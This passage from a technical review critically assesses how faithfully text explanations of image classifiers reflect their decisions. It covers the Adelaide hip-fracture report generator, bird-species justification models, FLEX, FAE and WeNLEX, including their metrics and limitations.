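| At random from a list written for the class and picture | 62–86% |
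| Similarity to the photograph (Text-To-Concept) | 35–49% |
| Similarity to an artificial image (TEXTER) | 25–63% |
| Largest influence score (FaithTrace) | 1–4% |

If the measure is right, between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the phrases selected by CLIP similarity counted against the classifier's answer. FaithTrace's own result is weaker evidence, because it chose phrases using the same score that was used to evaluate them. The measure may also make all the methods look worse than they are. Language models wrote the random phrases to suit the class, yet most of them lowered the class's score, when even unrelated phrases might be expected to lower it only about half the time. The measure also depends on CLIP to identify which change in the features corresponds to a phrase.

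Even so, this approach can reveal reasons for a prediction that naming the highlighted object would not. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Text-To-Concept chose "bird in motion", which could describe many photographs. FaithTrace chose "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. One could test the wetland explanation by putting the same jay on a different background and checking whether the classifier still predicts "little blue heron".

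## Hip fractures: a text generator trained on a radiologist's descriptions

CLIP's words come from captions on everyday pictures, but doctors describe X-rays in a small specialist vocabulary. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) instead used a radiologist's descriptions. They started with a classifier that already detected hip fractures and froze it, meaning its weights stayed fixed. They then trained a text generator on the classifier's internal features to describe each fracture in one sentence.

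### From hospital reports to fixed sentences

The data consist of 50,363 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,010 of them with a fracture. The paper calls them pelvic X-rays, but each image shows one hip, because a program had split every pelvic X-ray in two. The fracture count is doubtful, because the training, validation and test sets contain 2,923, 414 and 348 fractures, a total of only 3,685.

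Gale and colleagues had a sentence about each fracture from the original hospital report, but these sentences varied too much in structure and content to make good training material. Oakden-Rayner, a member of the team, explains in a blog post (*Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*) that doctors differ in their terms and grammar, and that even the same doctor would describe an X-ray differently on another day. Text generators of the time handled this variation poorly. Oakden-Rayner's examples from *TieNet* (2018), a system that wrote chest X-ray reports, include repetition, bad grammar and a finding on the wrong side of the body.

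Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, therefore relabelled the fractures by hand, recording how far the broken pieces had moved apart (displacement), whether the bone had broken into several fragments (comminution), and whether one piece had jammed into another (impaction). This took under three hours for all 4,010 fractures, or less than 2.7 seconds each, whereas producing the original dataset had taken six months. Relabelling was so much faster because describing a known hip fracture is easy, while finding one can be hard even for experts.

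A program then put the labels into a template. It already had the location of each fracture from the classifier's training data.

| Slot | Choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | subtle, mild, moderate, severe | mild |
| Comminuted | yes, no | yes |
| Impacted | yes, no | no |
| Location | part of the upper thigh bone | subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) |
| Torn-off ("avulsed") fragment | yes, no | no |

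The example labels produce the sentence "There is a mildly displaced, comminuted fracture of the subcapital neck of femur." Every image without a fracture got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study." The vocabulary has 26 words. If there are four locations, as in a later study of the same classifier, the template can produce at most 128 descriptions of a fracture (4 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2).

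### How the generator writes a sentence

The frozen classifier is a DenseNet, a type of image network with many direct connections between its layers. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, trained it to detect fractures and to tell whether a fracture lay inside or outside the capsule around the hip joint, so its training labels included rough location but not displacement, comminution or impaction. Its AUC for detection was 0.994, which means it gives a randomly chosen fractured hip a higher score than a randomly chosen unfractured one 99.4% of the time.

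Near its end, the DenseNet represents an image as an 8 by 8 grid, with 412 numbers in each cell. To make a diagnosis, it averages each of the 412 numbers over the grid and computes a score from the averages. The text generator uses the grid before this averaging, so it can distinguish one part of the hip from another.

The generator writes one word at a time and repeats these steps for each:

1. An attention step gives each of the 64 cells a weight between 0 and 1, based on the grid and on what the generator has written so far. It multiplies the numbers in each cell by that weight, so cells with a weight near 0 have little effect on the next word.
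2. The weighted grid goes into the first of two LSTM layers, and that layer's output goes into the second. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next. Here each layer's memory lets the generator keep track of its place in the sentence.
3. An output layer combines the second LSTM layer's state with the previous word and the weighted grid. It assigns a probability to each of 30 vocabulary entries, which are the 26 words and four markers for the start, the end, unknown words and padding.

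In symbols, the probabilities for word $t$ are

$$\tilde{y}_t=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_W(h_{1,t},\ f_E(y_{t-1}),\ \alpha_t\odot a)\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the grid, $\alpha_t$ holds the attention weights, $h_{1,t}$ is the state of the second LSTM layer and $y_{t-1}$ is the previous word. The function $f_E$ turns that word into a list of 256 numbers, $f_W$ gives every vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

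Training minimises the average surprise at the correct words:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}y_t^{\top}\log\tilde{y}_t$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sentence, and $y_t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the correct word, so each term is the logarithm of the probability that the generator gave to that word. (The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, which must be a slip.) The example sentence has 13 words and an end marker. If the generator gives "mildly" a probability of 0.5 and everything else in the sentence a probability of 1, the loss is 0.69 divided by 14, or about 0.05. The loss weights all words equally, so a wrong grade of displacement adds no more to it than a wrong "the".

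The formula compares the generator's words only with the radiologist's. It doesn't include the classifier's diagnosis, and the generator doesn't receive that diagnosis as an input.

Oakden-Rayner admits that the team didn't need an LSTM. A second classifier could have predicted the labels from the same features, and a program could have put them into the template. She expected this to give the same results because the task was so simple. The team chose the LSTM mainly so that they could add words and sentence structures later. The slots in the hip fracture text effectively hold predictions of what a radiologist would write, whereas those in the 2018 credit text held scores calculated from the model's behaviour.

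### How well the text matches the radiologist's

Gale and colleagues first scored the text with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and two- to four-word sequences in a generated text also occur in a reference text. They trained the same generator once on the original report sentences and once on the simplified ones, and tested both versions on the 348 fractures in the test set.

| Length of run | Trained on original reports | Trained on simplified sentences |
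|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 65.0 | 91.9 |
| 2 words | 37.9 | 83.8 |
| 3 words | 24.2 | 76.1 |
| 4 words | 15.9 | 67.7 |
| Combined score | 25.67 | 77.97 |

The simplified sentences were clearly easier to learn, which Gale and colleagues call unsurprising. The scores don't show that the second generator described fractures better, because each generator was scored against a different kind of reference text. Any two sentences from the same template share most of their words. If the generator writes "mildly" instead of the radiologist's "severely" in the example sentence, 12 of the 13 words still match and the BLEU score is 76. *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings* (Mahmood, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the location, side and severity of each finding, and also checks where the finding lies in the image.

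Since BLEU can't tell a serious error from a trivial one, Oakden-Rayner also compared the text with the X-rays for 200 of the test fractures:

| Text | Appropriate location | Appropriate description of the fracture's character |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital reports | 99% | 78% |
| Generated sentences | 90% | 98% |

The generator did better than the hospital reports on character largely because its descriptions were more complete. The reports' most common fault was leaving out the character, for example by mentioning a fracture but not its displacement. The generator rarely makes this mistake because its template always includes displacement. This completeness is still useful, because displacement and comminution usually determine how doctors treat a fracture.

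The generator gave the wrong location about 20 times, and the hospital reports did so about twice. Most of the generator's errors were neighbouring locations, which Oakden-Rayner considers unimportant. However, one of her examples is a fracture across the neck of the femur that the generator placed between the bony bumps below the neck. The generator's description therefore puts the fracture outside the joint capsule when it is inside, a distinction that matters clinically and that the classifier had learned from its own labels.

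The 98% is also hard to reconcile with the BLEU scores. About 8% of the generated words were missing from the reference sentences, or roughly one word per 13-word sentence. If the text had differed from the labels only where Oakden-Rayner found a fault, the figure would have been about 1%. She probably accepted neighbouring terms, such as "mildly" for a fracture she had earlier labelled as moderately displaced. Harmless variation may explain some of the gap, but the template leaves little room for it.

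Another problem is that the radiologist who judged the text had also written the labels. The generator had learned where she drew the line between mild and moderate, which gave it an advantage when she judged its sentences. The paper doesn't mention a second labeller or any attempt to hide which sentences came from the generator, and their fixed grammar would have made them easy to recognise anyway. A second radiologist could have shown how much of the 98% depended on one person's habits.

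### What the short sentences leave out

Simplifying the language made it learnable, but the resulting template has no way to express doubt. In a real report, a radiologist can call a fracture subtle and suggest a CT scan to confirm it. If the generator describes a fracture in a healthy hip, the sentence will include a location and a degree of displacement, just as it would for a real fracture.

About 92% of the images show no fracture, and for these the intended sentence is fixed and gives the answer without a reason. Oakden-Rayner criticises saliency maps on similar grounds, asking what it would mean to highlight the most important area of an X-ray that shows no fracture, a question the fixed sentence avoids without answering.

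The generator's vocabulary is limited to displacement, fragments and location, so it also can't describe abnormal bone, which was a weakness of the classifier. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) examined the classifier's errors on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips. The error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% for the six hips with abnormal bone, caused by Paget's disease or a severely deformed femoral head. Six cases are very few, but a doctor would want to know that the bone looked abnormal before relying on the diagnosis.

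The original reason for such a small vocabulary has weakened since 2018 because free-text generators have become much better. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who started from AI drafts wrote better chest X-ray reports and took 21.5% less time. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-drafting model whose image network learned from about six million image-report examples, compared with the few thousand fractures in Adelaide. But these systems write reports from images and do not explain a separate classifier's decisions. A richer vocabulary would let a generator mention Paget's disease, but it wouldn't show whether the disease had affected the classifier's answer.

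### What five doctors preferred

Gale and colleagues asked five doctors, each with three to seven years of experience after graduating, to rate explanations for 30 fractures, ten chosen at random from each of the mild, moderate and severe groups. For each case, the doctors saw a saliency map, a generated sentence, and the two together. They had to imagine that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and rated each explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect).

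| Explanation | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4.4 | 2–6 |
| Generated sentence | 7.0 | 6–8 |
| Both | 8.8 | 8–9 |

The preference is consistent, even with only five doctors. Every score for the map was at or below the lowest score for the sentence, and every score for the combination was at or above the highest score for the sentence alone. The preference also makes sense, because a doctor who reads "severely displaced" knows what to look for on the X-ray.

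All 30 hips were fractured, so the doctors never had to reject a wrong diagnosis. The sample also left out subtle fractures, where the doctors would have most needed help. They rated how satisfying each explanation was, and a correct description of a visible fracture is likely to be satisfying wherever it comes from. Gale and colleagues could have tested this by including the radiologist's own template sentences, which contain no information about the classifier. If those had also scored about 7, the ratings would have reflected the quality of the description rather than what it revealed about the classifier's diagnosis.

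The score of 8.8 needs careful interpretation because the map and the sentence come from separate processes. SmoothGrad produced the maps by averaging gradient-based maps over many slightly noisy copies of an image, which reduces speckle. The LSTM produced the sentence and has its own attention weights. A doctor who sees a coloured region next to the word "comminuted" may conclude that the classifier responded to bone fragments there, but nothing in the system connects the word to the region. The attention weights could have provided a map for each word, but it would have shown where the generator took its information from, not why the classifier diagnosed a fracture.

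### Whether the sentence explains the diagnosis

Gale and colleagues suggest that the classifier had already learned features related to displacement and fragmentation while learning to detect fractures. Oakden-Rayner finds this reassuring and concludes that the contents of the black box are "pretty sensible". The results show that the generator could recover this information from the classifier's features, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer.

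A toy classifier with two features shows how. Suppose one feature measures how clearly the edge of the bone is interrupted, the other measures how far the pieces have moved apart, and the diagnosis uses only the first:

| Hip | Interrupted edge (weight 1) | Distance moved (weight 0) | Fracture score | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | mildly displaced |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | severely displaced |

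Both sentences are true, and the generator wrote both from the classifier's features, but displacement did not affect either diagnosis. The real classifier reduces 412 averages to a fracture score, so the features can change in many ways without changing the diagnosis, and the generator can use any of those changes when it writes.

The generator may also have learned to recognise much of what it describes, rather than relying on what the classifier had learned. As the paper's equations are written, the first LSTM layer receives 412 numbers from each of 64 cells, or 26,368 in total. With 512 units, that layer would need about 54 million weights for this input alone, nearly forty times as many as the whole DenseNet has. A generator of that size might learn to recognise displacement from fairly general image features. It would have been useful to train the same generator on a frozen network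 that had never learned about fractures. If its sentences had been almost as good, the descriptions would be weak evidence of what the fracture classifier had learned.

The 2022 audit offers some evidence that the classifier did use displacement. The classifier's AUC was 0.964 for subtle fractures, 0.998 for mildly displaced ones and 1.000 for moderately and severely displaced ones. But the audit included only nine subtle fractures, and other visible signs also become clearer as the pieces of bone move apart, so these results don't establish that displacement itself caused the difference.

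The audit also suggests that the classifier may base its diagnoses on a feature that the generated sentences could not have described. Grad-CAM maps tended to mark the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. The maps almost never strongly marked the outer edge, even where the bone was plainly broken. The classifier missed one significantly displaced fracture in which the broken pieces happened to line up into what could pass for an intact curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn against concluding much from one error or from saliency maps. But if the classifier does rely on this curve, "severely displaced" explains the diagnosis poorly even though it accurately describes the fracture, and no sentence from the template would help a doctor foresee that the classifier would miss such a case.

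A more serious mismatch could arise if a classifier relies on something other than the bone. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained a different hip-fracture model that had an AUC of 0.78. When they tested it on fractured and unfractured hips matched on patient details, such as age and recent falls, and hospital details, such as the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52, about as good as guessing. A text generator added to that model and trained on a radiologist's descriptions would learn to write about displacement and never mention the scanner. But when Badgeley and colleagues retested the Adelaide classifier in the same way, its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match.

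The sentence can contradict the diagnosis because the generator doesn't receive the classifier's answer. It could describe a fracture in a hip that the classifier labels healthy, or the reverse. Gale and colleagues do not report how often the sentence matched the diagnosis. They left unfractured hips out of the BLEU test because they expected the generator to reproduce the standard sentence perfectly, so the published scores do not show whether it ever described a fracture that wasn't there.

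### The comparison with human explanations

Gale and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They acknowledge that people often explain a decision after making it, and that the explanation may not match how they decided. Doctors routinely accept such explanations from radiologists, so Gale and colleagues see no reason to demand more from a machine. Oakden-Rayner makes the same point in the blog post, writing that "other humans are black boxes to us" and that the written report is usually all the explanation a doctor gets.

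This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a text merely because it was written after the decision. Oakden-Rayner also explains how doctors use a report without knowing what the radiologist was thinking. They check that the description fits the conclusion and that the location fits the image. If a report describes an irregular mass but concludes that there is no sign of cancer, one of the two statements must be wrong.

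The generated sentence allows only part of this check. A doctor can still compare it with the X-ray, and may reject a "severely displaced" fracture if the bone looks intact. But every description in the training data begins by stating that there is a fracture, so the generated sentence contains its own conclusion and will nearly always be consistent with it, whatever the classifier's reasons were. A radiologist's description and conclusion at least come from the same person, who can answer questions about both.

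Oakden-Rayner later became more sceptical about using explanations to judge single decisions. The doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021) accepts that explanations can give a broad idea of how a model works, but says they rarely help users decide whether a particular answer is right. It cites several studies where explanations made clinicians less likely to notice bad AI decisions. An article in the thesis, written with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, recommends thorough testing as a more direct route to safety. Such testing can reveal problems like the one found in the 2022 audit, where the classifier, at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, detected 95.5% of the fractures in the Adelaide test but only 75.0% of those from Stanford University Medical Center.

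## Tying learned descriptions to the classifier they explain

The hip-fracture generator could contradict the diagnosis. A simple way to prevent this is to give the generator the classifier's answer as well as the features. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) had already done this with photographs of birds.

"Generating Visual Explanations" (Hendricks et al., 2016) distinguishes introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which describes visible evidence that fits the output. If a model classifies a bird as a western grebe, "filter 2 has a high activation" would be introspection and "it has red eyes" would be justification. The paper focuses on justification because it is more useful to people who don't know how image networks work. But "it has red eyes" can be a good justification even if the classifier ignored the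 eyes.

### Learning what people write about a species

The training data were 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five human-written descriptions of each photograph. The annotators described the bird but did not explain why it belonged to its species. An LSTM learned to write similar sentences from a classifier's image features and a species label.

Hendricks and colleagues also rewarded sentences that identified the species. During training, another network predicted the species from each generated sentence, without the photograph, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the correct species. A sentence that mentions a black bird's red eye would therefore get a higher reward than "a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species.

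This reward encourages the generator to mention whatever distinguishes species in human descriptions, whether or not the classifier uses it. The guessing network identified the species from 59% of the generated sentences but only 22% of the human ones. The generator had learned to describe the species more than the individual bird.

The label could even override the photograph. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the generator described a red belly and a blue head, neither of which was in the photograph.

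Comparing the text with human descriptions doesn't expose this problem, because text written without the photograph scores almost as well as text from the full version. On METEOR, which counts matching words and synonyms, the full version scored 29.2, a version that received only the species name scored 27.9, and one that received only the image features scored 27.7. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five versions for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, and the name-only version had 2.92, where random ranking would give 3.

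In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to keep explanations from mentioning features that weren't in the picture. Their generator writes 100 candidate sentences, and a program looks for each phrase, such as "red beak", in the photograph. A network called the phrase-critic scores how well the phrases fit the image. It was trained partly on human sentences with altered details, such as "yellow beak" instead of "yellow belly". The critic should reject "blue head" if the cliff swallow in the photograph doesn't have one. But it would accept a visible black cheek patch that played no part in the classification, because it doesn't use the classifier.

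### Justifications with a map of their own

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) collected texts that were closer to explanations. For 18,030 photographs of activities, people who knew the correct activity completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…". Other people justified answers to questions about photographs, such as "Is this a healthy meal?". These texts give people's reasons for the given answer, not a model's.

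The PJ-X system uses two attention maps. The answering model uses the first to choose an answer. The explanation model then makes the second from the photograph, the question and the answer, and writes its sentence from the regions highlighted in that map. Users see the second map, which the system learned to make while learning to write human-like justifications.

Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had outlined as evidence. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

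| Task | Answering model's map | Map shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.39 |

They present this as a success because training on text helped the system find the evidence. The result is less encouraging if the map is supposed to explain the answer. For activities, the map used to produce the answer had almost nothing in common with the regions people chose, while the map shown to users matched those regions much better. Attention maps are an imperfect record of what influenced an answer, so this difference doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence shown to users, but comparing the maps with human regions can't show that the model used that evidence.

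The explanations helped people recognise mistakes. Participants saw the photograph and the correct answer, but not the model's answer, and judged whether the model had been right. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.0% for questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities, where guessing would give 50%.

However, the explanation model writes its text to fit the model's answer. When PJ-X wrongly answered "vacuuming", it wrote a justification for that answer. Someone who knows the correct activity can spot the error from the text without learning what caused it. This test would detect an explanation that didn't fit the answer, but not one that gave the wrong reason for it.

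### Linking words to the classifier's features

Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) object in *FLEX* that such generators can repeat what people usually say about a class. The 2016 generator wrote the same sentence about two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows. It mentioned black streaks on the crown, which were visible in only one photograph.

A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the photograph, but can't tell from the photograph whether the classifier hardly used a visible feature. Human descriptions distinguish the cardinal by its black cheek patch. For one photograph, a classifier's confidence in "cardinal" fell from 0.96 to 0.77 when the researchers covered the patch, and to 0.67 when they covered the crown. A sentence that mentioned only the cheek patch would be true but omit the feature that seemed to matter more. This is only one photograph, though, and the larger fall could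 also be due to covering a larger area.

FLEX tries to find words for the features the classifier used:

1. It computes how strongly each feature map, or channel, affects the predicted class, using gradients as Grad-CAM does. In each layer, it keeps the smallest set of maps that together have more than 80% of the weight.
2. It links each of these maps to the noun or adjective that most often accompanies it in the training data.
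3. It starts with the most important maps in the last layer and works backwards through the maps that influence them, collecting their words. For the cardinal, the words are "red" and "crown".
4. It trains an LSTM to imitate human descriptions, with an extra reward for words such as these.

The link between word $w$ and feature map $v$ is Dice's coefficient:

$$\text{score}(w,v)=\frac{2\times\text{occur}(w,v)}{\text{count}(w)+\text{count}(v)}$$

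Suppose a map is important in 100 training photographs, "red" appears in 120 descriptions, and the two coincide 80 times. The score for "red" is 160/220, or 0.73. If "crown" appears in 300 descriptions and coincides with the map 90 times, its score is 180/400, or 0.45. The map gets the word "red" because its score is higher.

The score measures how often a word and a feature occur together, not what the feature responds to. If a map responds to a pointed crest and nearly all the crested birds in the data are red cardinals, it may also get the word "red". TextCAM can make a similar mistake when its reference pictures share a background.

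### How much the classifier counts in the reward

The reward for each word depends on three lists: the words linked to the classifier's features, the words in this photograph's description, and the words people use for the species. A word on a list of $n$ words gets a reward of $-\log(n/|D|)$, where $|D|$ is the size of the dictionary, so words on shorter lists get a larger reward. The table uses the three lists that Wickramanayake and colleagues give for the cardinal and assumes a dictionary of 1,200 words.

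| Word | Classifier's features (2 words) | This photograph (6 words) | Species (8 words) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, crown | 6.40 | 5.30 | 5.01 | 16.71 |
| black, cheekpatch, belly, beak | 0 | 5.30 | 5.01 | 10.31 |
| grey, wing | 0 | 0 | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The crown gets a larger reward than the cheek patch, as intended, but the cheek patch still gets over 60% as much. A word that appeared only on the classifier's list would get 6.40, less than the cheek patch. If a classifier recognised cardinals by the branches they sit on, and people rarely mentioned branches, FLEX would therefore be rewarded more for mentioning the cheek patch than the branches. The method is weakest where the classifier's reasons differ most from people's, because two of the three lists come from human descriptions.

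For each word of the sentence, training minimises

$$-\log P(w_t)-\lambda\max_i\,(z_i P_i)$$

where $P(w_t)$ is the probability that the generator gives to the next word of the human description, $P_i$ is the probability it gives to dictionary word $i$, and $z_i$ is that word's total from the table. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the reward. When FLEX explains a new photograph, it no longer uses the lists. It relies on what it learned from them and on the classifier's features, weighted by their importance to the prediction.

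### How FLEX compared with the earlier generators

Wickramanayake and colleagues introduced a measure called DREL. For birds, it takes the body part nearest the peak of a Grad-CAM map, finds the words for that part in the human description, and calculates the share of those words that also appear in the generated text. For activities, it uses objects in the highlighted regions. They compared FLEX with the 2016 generator and PJ-X, and measured similarity to human texts with BLEU.

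| Generator | DREL, birds | DREL, activities | BLEU, birds | BLEU, activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 17.85 | 16.11 | 30.16 | 19.11 |
| 2016 generator | 15.67 | 13.46 | 28.43 | 13.71 |
| PJ-X | 15.02 | 13.92 | 27.94 | 19.88 |

FLEX had the highest DREL score on both datasets, but only by about two points. The scores seem to be percentages, in which case even FLEX left out more than 80% of the relevant words. Without the weighted features and the reward, its score for birds was 13.67, so these additions helped. The researchers seem to have chosen $\lambda$ using the same test photographs, but every non-zero value they tried gave a score of at least 17.02, so this choice doesn't explain the lead. More seriously, FLEX selects features with the same kind of gradients that produce the Grad-CAM map, which gives it an advantage on this test.

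DREL would detect a sentence that didn't mention the marked part. It doesn't check the part's colour or shape, and it doesn't penalise extra parts, so a sentence that listed every part of the bird would get a perfect score. When a map marked the throat of a Bohemian waxwing, FLEX generated "a black crown, a black bill, and a black throat". The map marks only the throat's location, so it doesn't support the mention of the crown, the bill or any colour.

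Wickramanayake and colleagues also examined photographs that the classifier had misclassified. They counted an explanation as a correct insight if every feature it mentioned was common to the true and predicted species, and 70.51% of explanations qualified. For a fox sparrow that the classifier took for a sage thrasher, FLEX mentioned a speckled belly and breast and a short pointy bill. These shared features may be why the classifier confused the two species, but any sufficiently vague description would also pass the test. An explanation would fail if it mentioned a feature that only one of the species has, even if that feature had caused the error.

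### Describing whichever region the map marks

*Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) links the text to a map more directly. Its system, FAE, makes an attention map for each word from the classifier's features. During training, FAE computes a second map for each word using the words that come later in the sentence, and learns to bring the two maps closer together. When FAE explains a new photograph, a user can replace the attention map with a Grad-CAM map.

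Their test also starts from the body part nearest the Grad-CAM peak. FAE scores zero if it doesn't mention that part. Otherwise, the score depends on how well its phrase, such as "white belly", matches a phrase that people used for the same part. Using Grad-CAM maps raised the score from 39.42 to 44.33 for birds, but only from 28.40 to 29.76 for activities, where just 150 photographs had the necessary labels.

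This test would catch a wrong colour that DREL might miss. But when FAE is given a Grad-CAM map, that same map determines which part FAE has to mention, so a higher score shows that FAE can follow the map, not that the map or the description is faithful to the classifier.

FAE describes whatever is in the marked region of an image, much as a person would. It can also use a map of where a person looked. Given one such map, it described a white belly and a breast with brown and black spots. This description reads like any other FAE explanation, even though the map contained no information about the classifier's decision.

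### A true sentence with the wrong reason

The waxwing shows what these tests can miss. Suppose the classifier recognises the throat patch by its outline and ignores its colour. The photograph shows a black throat, the map marks it, and the generator writes "because it has a black throat". These invented confidences show how someone could discover the mistake:

| Change to the photograph | Confidence in "Bohemian waxwing" |
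|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Cover the throat | 0.40 |
| Make the patch brown but keep its outline | 0.94 |
| Keep the patch black but change its outline | 0.42 |

The sentence passes DREL because it mentions the throat. It passes the FAE test if people also wrote "black throat", and the phrase-critic would accept it because the throat is black. Covering the throat also seems to confirm the explanation, because it removes the outline along with the colour. Only changing them separately shows that the colour didn't matter. A user who believed the sentence would wrongly expect the classifier to fail on a waxwing whose throat looked brown in poor light.

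Editing photographs like this isn't always practical. For their influence score, Yamauchi and colleagues change the classifier's internal features instead. They also move the features away from the phrase to check whether confidence in the predicted class falls. For "black throat", neither change should affect this classifier much, so their test could expose the error if CLIP can separate the patch's colour from its outline.

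### Turning the explanation back into an X-ray

*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) includes the classifier in the generator's training. If an explanation contains what the classifier used, another network should be able to turn it into a picture that the classifier processes in the same way as the original. An explanation that omitted the outline of the waxwing's throat should fail this test, because the new picture would lack that outline.

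WeNLEX writes one sentence to explain each diagnosis made by a chest X-ray classifier, which can report several conditions at once. It is weakly supervised, meaning nobody has to write an explanation for each training image. It needs only five sentences per diagnosis, taken from radiologists' reports and not paired with the X-rays being explained. That is 35 sentences for seven diagnoses, compared with 35,600 in the full training set. But the text network had already learned from many other radiology sentences, so it did not learn the language from those 35 alone.

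WeNLEX represents each sentence as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. To make its sentences sound like a radiologist's, training reduces the distance between the generated embeddings and the five examples for that diagnosis:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are generated sentences, $y$ and $y'$ are examples, $k$ measures similarity, and the bars indicate averages. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The result is zero when the average similarity between the groups equals the average similarity within each group.

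This makes the text plausible. For faithfulness, an image network turns each embedding into a greyscale picture, and the classifier processes it. Training then reduces

$$\Bigl\lVert \phi(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(G(s_i))\Bigr\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is now the original X-ray, $s_i$ is the embedding of one of its $n$ sentences, $G$ is the image network, and $\phi$ gives the classifier's internal features. WeNLEX averages over the sentences because the original features contain information about all the diagnoses together. It also trains each generated picture to produce the classifier's original answer for its diagnosis, even if that answer was wrong.

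A sentence describing a healthy lung should do badly on both goals. But the features come from a fairly early layer and include much that may not affect the diagnosis, so a sentence can help reproduce them by describing something irrelevant to it. For the other goal, the image network could take a shortcut by learning to draw a standard pneumonia picture whenever the embedding indicates "pneumonia".

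The image network also receives the embedding rather than the words, which WeNLEX writes out only after training, when it explains a new X-ray. The embedding can therefore carry information that the image network uses to make a picture that works for the classifier, but that the sentence doesn't express. The training also doesn't require the picture to look like an X-ray to a person. To check whether the sentence itself carries the needed information, one could paraphrase it, turn the paraphrase into a new embedding, and see whether the resulting picture still produces the same features and diagnosis.

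### What the WeNLEX results support

Rio-Torto and colleagues tested whether the explanations identified regions that mattered to the classifier. They used CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays and text, to locate what each sentence described, then covered those regions and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They also used an evidence score, which measures whether a sentence mentions the findings the classifier reported, such as a lung opacity. Finally, they had CheXagent predict the classifier's answer from the sentence alone.

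| Version | Evidence score (out of 100) | Answer changed after covering | Answer recovered from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on an explanation for every case | 10.37 | 97.63% | 89.97% |
| WeNLEX, plausibility goal only | 7.60 | 91.95% | 86.89% |
| With matching features | 9.30 | 92.48% | 77.84% |
| With matching features and answers | 9.40 | 91.48% | 90.46% |
| All goals, classifier trained at the same time | 10.61 | 95.65% | 91.21% |

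The three middle rows give the fairest comparison because they explain the same frozen classifier. Adding both faithfulness goals made the covering result only slightly lower than with plausibility alone. The ordinary generator had the highest rate, although Rio-Torto and colleagues call this kind unfaithful. It explained a different classifier, so its higher rate doesn't prove that its text was better, but the test doesn't support the claim that WeNLEX is more faithful.

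All the rates are above 90%, so this classifier may change its answer whenever someone covers part of the X-ray. The paper reports no comparison with covering random regions of the same size. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the 35 example sentences for people without medical training, and the researchers trained WeNLEX on the new versions. CheXagent then recovered the answer from only 64.35% of the texts, but covering the regions still changed 91.43% of the answers. The covering test therefore seems insensitive to large changes in the text.

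This test would detect a sentence that pointed to a region the classifier didn't need but, like covering the waxwing's throat, would miss one that named the wrong feature in the right region. Yamauchi and colleagues add that covering a region works poorly when the evidence is a relation between parts. An enlarged heart, for example, is large compared with the chest, so the evidence isn't all in one small area.

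The evidence score rose from 7.60 to 9.40, which is still very low. When the researchers trained the final frozen-classifier version three times with different random starts, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The score would detect a sentence that mentioned an opacity the classifier hadn't reported, but it would miss a case where the classifier reported both an opacity and pneumonia and had based the pneumonia diagnosis on something other than the opacity.

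CheXagent recovered the frozen classifier's answers more often from the final version's text (90.46%) than from the X-ray alone (82.47%). But text can make the answer recoverable just by naming the diagnosis, as radiologists' explanations often do. The test would therefore detect a wrong answer but not a wrong reason for the right one. Rio-Torto and colleagues used CheXagent in place of human readers and report no test with clinicians.

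Training the classifier together with WeNLEX raised its AUC from 0.651 to 0.673, where 0.5 is chance. This is useful if a developer can retrain the classifier, but the explanations then apply to the retrained classifier, not the original one.

### Matching the classifier's response to changes

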